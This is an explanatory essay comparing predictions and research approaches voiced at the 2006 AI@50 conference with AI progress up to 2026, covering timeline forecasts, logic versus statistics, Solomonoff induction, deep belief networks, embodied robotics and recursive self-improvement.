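The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a definition of AGI. The system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events,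 expected it by 2047.

These answers allow a rough comparison with AI@50 for the same target year. Interpolating linearly between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 gives about 60% by 2056, and multiplying by the 80% chance that it happens at all gives 48%. This is a crude way to combine medians, and the panel left out physical work, which the AI@50 question did not. Even so, by this estimate, experts in 2026 saw about even odds of something close to human-level AI by 2056, whereas four in five voters in 2006 chose a later date or "never".

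The experts of 2026 may still be too cautious. The Institute also asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR reported that a model from the AI company Anthropic had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic.

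A group with much shorter timelines did well on some of these near-term questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Many were junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety, so they were no more representative than the AI@50 audience, but their median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research and development. A good forecast one year ahead is only modest evidence for a forecast fifteen years ahead, particularly when the longer forecast depends on work that is much harder to test than software.

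## The dispute over which methods would lead to human-level AI

The speakers at AI@50 also disagreed about how to build human-level AI. Some wanted machines to reason by logic, and others wanted them to estimate probabilities. Different speakers argued for studying human psychology, searching the web, imitating the brain and building robots. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Their success supports the speakers who backed statistics, data and neural networks, though most language models use a design that was not introduced until 2017.

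### Logic against statistics

McCarthy still preferred logic-based AI in 2006. He wanted to write facts about the world as statements in mathematical logic and have a program solve problems by reasoning from them. The program could use the same fact for different tasks. For example, it could use the fact that a door is locked to plan a route or to explain why somebody is late.

Ron Brachman and Hector Levesque took the title of their talk, "A Large Part of Human Thought", from the 1955 proposal, which suggested that much of thinking consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture. Brachman argued that this idea had been a common basis for much of AI since.

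Common sense was the main difficulty, because it often means jumping to conclusions. People told that Tweety is a bird assume that Tweety can fly, and they drop the assumption when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary logic does not allow this, since adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. McCarthy explained in October 2006 why the logic itself had to change. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1929 that ordinary logic can already derive every statement that holds in all the situations where the premises hold. An extension that derives more must therefore let a program infer statements that are false in some of those situations. "Nonmonotonic" systems do this by considering only preferred situations, such as those in which birds are normal. McCarthy admitted that nobody knew how to do this generally enough. In practice a human designer often picked the preferred situations for each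 subject.

In *The logicist manifesto* (2008), the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that logic-based AI should split from the rest of the field, including neural networks, and become a self-contained discipline. In *New-Millennium Logic, Computing, & the Mind*, Bringsjord and Licato describe the classical aim of AI as building a machine that can itself use logic at the human level. A program that gets the right answers from statistics would not meet that aim.

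David Mumford thought the argument was already over, saying that probabilistic methods had gradually displaced "brittle" logic over the previous fifty years. A rule-based system is brittle if it fails when a case does not fit its rules, whereas a probabilistic system can weigh incomplete or conflicting evidence. Eugene Charniak, a language researcher at Brown, said that statistics had taken over language processing "because it works". This success was strong evidence for using statistics in the language tasks of 2006, but it did not show that statistics would be enough for human-level AI.

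Even McCarthy may have changed his view a little. Grace Solomonoff recalls him telling her in 2011 that he had shifted his focus from deductive logic towards a more probabilistic system.

### Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction

Ray Solomonoff had argued for probability since the 1956 project, and McCarthy gave him one of his best ideas. According to the Foresight Institute's obituary of Solomonoff, he asked McCarthy how to continue a long sequence of symbols that described events in the real world. The next day McCarthy told him to imagine finding a computer in an old house that was printing exactly that sequence, and asked whether he wouldn't bet that the next symbol it printed would be right.

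Solomonoff's theory considers every program that could be running on such a computer. Each program is a string of binary digits, and a program of N digits gets a weight of 2^−N. That is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each digit, so every extra digit halves the weight. In 1960 he first gave a sequence the weight of its shortest description. He then decided that other descriptions should count too, so the probability of a sequence x became

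P(x) = 2^−N₁ + 2^−N₂ + 2^−N₃ + …

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the lengths of all the programs whose output begins with x.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and, to keep the sum small, only three programs produce it. The lengths here are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 over and over | 8 | 1/256 | 0 |
| A longer program that does the same | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 |
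| Print 010101, then 1s for ever | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1 |

In units of 1/4,096, the weights are 16, 4 and 1. The probability that the next digit is 0 is therefore 20/21, or about 95%. If the next digit is 1, the first two programs are eliminated and the third has all the weight.

The choice of computer affects the lengths only slightly. A program written for one machine will run on another if a translator of fixed length comes first, so changing machines can alter the weights only by a limited factor. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with partly resolving the old philosophical problem of which probability to start from when using Bayes's rule to revise it in light of evidence.

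In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the method learns fast. If the sequence is generated by a computable process, possibly a random one, that takes K binary digits to describe, the expected total of the squared errors in the method's predicted probabilities is at most about 0.35K. For a process with a 100-digit description, that limit is about 35 even if the sequence never ends, so the errors must eventually become very small.

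No computer can carry out the full calculation. A program may print the first few symbols correctly and then keep running without output, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever print another symbol. Ray Solomonoff said in the abstract of his AI@50 talk (in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*) that this did not prevent practical prediction. One can test as many programs as time allows, and any method that avoids the problem must completely ignore some possible patterns.

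In the abstract, he also complains that the usual feedforward neural networks, in which signals pass through once from input to output, do not use recursion and so have severely limited power. Language models partly overcome this limit because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next. They predict symbols, as he wanted, but by adjusting the strengths of connections rather than searching through programs.

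### Psychology or data

Pat Langley thought AI had taken a wrong turn when it lost touch with psychology. In *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, a later version of his AI@50 talk, he points out how much the field owed to studies of human thinking. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving problems, and the records led them to describe problem solving as a search through possible steps, guided by rules of thumb because there are too many to try them all. Studies of human thought also inspired programs made of if-then rules.

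Langley blames the split partly on the commercial success of programs that did one narrow thing, and on faster computers, which made blind search and statistics more attractive. He also says researchers became obsessed with numerical scores, which led to "mindless 'bakeoffs'" between programs. He does not think brain research can replace psychology, because in his view it has explained little beyond low-level perception and action.

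Peter Norvig's example of Arabic-to-English translation was a good answer to Langley. Nobody on the team that built the system spoke Arabic, so they had plainly not copied their own understanding of the language. Norvig suggested that searching the huge store of data on the web could help solve traditional AI problems without any account of human psychology.

### Neural networks and the brain

Minsky was one of the first people to work on neural networks. In 1950, while Minsky was a student at Harvard, he and Dean Edmunds built a simple one that could learn. He told the AI@50 audience that he gave up this work because he became convinced that other approaches using computers could make progress. Grace Solomonoff quotes him as saying in 2010 that none of his ideas for making networks learn "seemed likely to lead to high-level kinds of idea", and that Ray Solomonoff's symbolic scheme for prediction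 had replaced them. Language models combine the two approaches, since they are neural networks that predict symbols.

Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute and Richard Granger said that scientists had learned a great deal about the brain in the previous decade and that these findings suggested ways to build intelligent programs. Geoffrey Hinton and Simon Osindero had a more immediate result, a way to train networks with many layers. The extra layers matter because each can combine features found by the layer below, such as the strokes that make up a digit. But according to *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, people had thought such networks too difficult to train, and the networks often did worse than those with only one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output).

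In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) wanted a network that could generate images as well as recognise them. To learn, it has to infer which hidden units probably caused an image, and it cannot consider them one at a time because evidence for one cause can make another less likely. If a house suddenly jumps, an earthquake or a truck hitting the house could explain it, but once people know there was an earthquake, they have little reason to suspect a truck. Considering the units together is also impractical, because a layer of 500 units that are each on or off has 2^500 possible combinations, far too many to check.

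Hinton and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training one layer at a time:

1. They connected the image's pixels to a layer of hidden units, with no connections inside either layer. In this arrangement, called a restricted Boltzmann machine, the pixels alone fix each hidden unit's chance of being on.
2. They showed the network an image, let the hidden units switch on or off, and had those units reconstruct the image. The reconstruction then set the hidden units again.
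3. They changed each connection in proportion to how often both its ends were on together for the real image, minus how often this happened for the reconstruction. The network thus became more likely to produce images like the real ones.
4. They froze these connections, treated the hidden units' activity as new data, and trained the next layer on it in the same way.
5. When every layer had a good starting point, they fine-tuned the whole network, because the lower layers had learned before the higher ones existed.

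If learning is perfect at each step, adding a layer can only raise a lower bound on the probability the network assigns to the training data. The faster rule in step 3 lacks this guarantee, but it worked well in practice.

The researchers trained their network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and tested it on another 10,000. It had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million connections. After the layer-by-layer stage, it got 2.49% of the test digits wrong. Fine-tuning and more training data reduced this to 1.25%, and the whole process took about a week. The best rival methods got 1.4% and 1.51% wrong under the same conditions, which excluded information about which pixels were next to each other. Programs that used this information and extra, distorted images had already reached 0.4%. The 2006 network was still good evidence that deep networks could learn.

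### Brooks and intelligence without a central model

Rodney Brooks spoke on "Intelligence and Bodies". He had argued since the 1980s that AI should begin with simple robots in the real world instead of programs that reason about a description of it. *Robots as Powerful Allies for the Study of Embodied Cognition* (2018) quotes his 1991 conclusion that it is "better to use the world as its own model". For example, a robot that can look at a chair again does not need to store the chair's location.

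Brooks built his robots' control systems in layers, each a fairly simple link from sensors to motors. In his robot Allen, the first layer kept the robot from hitting obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Allen seemed to explore with a purpose, although no part of it contained an overall plan.

Vincent Müller told the conference that Brooks had misunderstood what was new about his own robots. In *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, Müller (2007) argues that the only real difference between Brooks's robots and those run by ordinary programs is that Brooks's have no central controller. Both kinds have bodies, and neither represents anything to itself. A number in an ordinary program may stand for a place in a room, but only to the programmer, just as the level in a thermometer stands for temperature only to the person reading it.

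This argument depends on what counts as a representation. Some philosophers think a state can represent something just because its function is to track that thing, as a pattern in a frog's brain tracks flies. On their view, both kinds of machine might contain real representations. Müller leaves that question open. He thinks machines without central control could become fully intelligent agents, but not conscious ones.

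He also reports practical objections from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Norvig. Robots built in Brooks's way struggle to combine sensor readings over time, are hard to adapt to a new task, and, with enough layers, become hard for even their designers to understand. Commercial robots therefore usually used quick reactions only in their lowest layer.

Nils Nilsson told the conference that there were many routes to human-level AI. McCarthy agreed at least that it would be "silly" to put all resources into either the engineering approach or the imitation of the nervous system. This was good advice, since Dartmouth College had given network models only one session in the programme, and a field that backed only its most popular method might have dropped them.

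### What happened to each position

Norvig's position has held up best. Language models learn from more text than any team could read, and their builders did not need a theory of how people understand language. Charniak was right that statistics would keep working, although neural networks have replaced most of the statistical methods language researchers used in 2006.

Hinton was right about neural networks and about the importance of their size. He and his colleagues noted that their network had about as many connections as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, and suggested that matching human vision might take much bigger networks. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed the Turing test in San Diego, has 405 billion connections, about 240,000 times as many as their network.

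The layer-by-layer method did not last. The University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate* calls restricted Boltzmann machines pivotal in training deep networks. But AIhub's *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards* (2024) points out that modern text generators use a different design, the transformer, and engineers now normally train all its layers together. Part of the 2006 recipe survives in language models, which also learn first from unlabelled data and are fine-tuned afterwards. Sejnowski and Granger deserve less of the credit, because the transformer did not come from new discoveries about the brain.

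Logic is being used again, now to check proofs that language models write. The program Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so a model can guess freely and Lean will reject any faulty proof. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad this way, after people had translated the problems into Lean's language. By late 2026 Lean had also checked AI-written proofs of problems that had been open for years. However, Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Common sense is also much harder to state formally than mathematics, so these systems are still some way from the general reasoner that McCarthy wanted.

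Defenders of logic reply that prediction alone is too narrow. Belle's *On the relevance of logic for AI* argues that statistical associations give a system only a limited ability to understand the world, and recommends combining logic with learning. The use of Lean supports combining the two, but it is weaker evidence for Belle's claim about understanding, because the language model still has to find the proof.

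Psychologists have a similar reply. The Association for Psychological Science's *Human Insights for Machine Smarts* says that AI is best suited to rote tasks and needs to handle uncertainty more as people do. The first point is out of date now that AI can prove new theorems. The second may still be right, but a machine could learn to handle uncertainty well without copying people. Langley could fairly point out that many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, much as Newell and Simon's subjects did, but nobody had to program those steps from a theory of human thought.

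Brooks's case is weakest for language and mathematics, where models without bodies do well. It is stronger for robots, because text gives a machine no physical feedback when its grip is wrong. Müller's version is harder to judge because, although nobody programs a central model of the world into a language model, researchers disagree about how far it learns one from text.

### Hall on machines that improve themselves

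The 1955 proposal listed self-improvement among the problems for the 1956 project, and J. Storrs Hall returned to it at AI@50. A machine that could improve its own methods might make the choice among the other approaches less important. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) begins with Turing's estimate that about sixty people would need fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand. Turing proposed writing a "child machine" instead and teaching it.

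Half a century of attempts to build a machine that improves itself without limit had failed. Programs improved for a while and then stopped, including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted. Many people in the field concluded that such a machine is impossible, and called the belief that it could exist the "bootstrap fallacy".

Hall separated the question of whether AI could exceed human intelligence from whether it could match it. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine could presumably build another like it, but it does not follow that either could build something more intelligent. He also set speed aside, because a machine made a thousand times faster might read a book in a second without being able to learn anything that a person could not.

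The best theoretical argument for the bootstrap fallacy concerns bias. Every learner has to favour some patterns over others, and the more strongly it does so, the faster it learns and the fewer things it can learn. A learner fast enough to be useful might therefore always reach a limit. Hall answered that individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others start from different ones, and there is no obvious limit to what the scientific community can learn. If people can build one machine as able as a research scientist, they can build a community of them.

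This is a good reply, but it applies only once machines have reached that level. Hall drew the same conclusion, and expected any rapid takeoff to come more slowly than some writers feared. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI. He cited the computer scientist Lou Steinberg's explanation that understanding what a program is for can require almost any knowledge about the world.

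That prediction has not held up well. Language models learned much of this knowledge from text, and programming became one of their strongest skills. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. AlphaEvolve, the system that found the new method for multiplying matrices, also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. Google DeepMind said this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

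Ray Solomonoff had expected a similar loop in hardware, with AI helping to bring down the cost of computing more quickly. In the abstract of his AI@50 talk, dated 2003 on his website, he wrote that he would be "much surprised" if the resulting "singularity" took as long as twenty years, but it has not arrived in that time.

Mingchen Zhuge, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology who helped organise a workshop on self-improving AI, said in Foom's article on recursive self-improvement that the work was still at an early stage. A single gain of 1% does not refute the bootstrap fallacy, especially when people chose the goal. Eurisko also improved for a while. The harder test is whether each improvement helps AI find the next one, even after the easy gains have gone.
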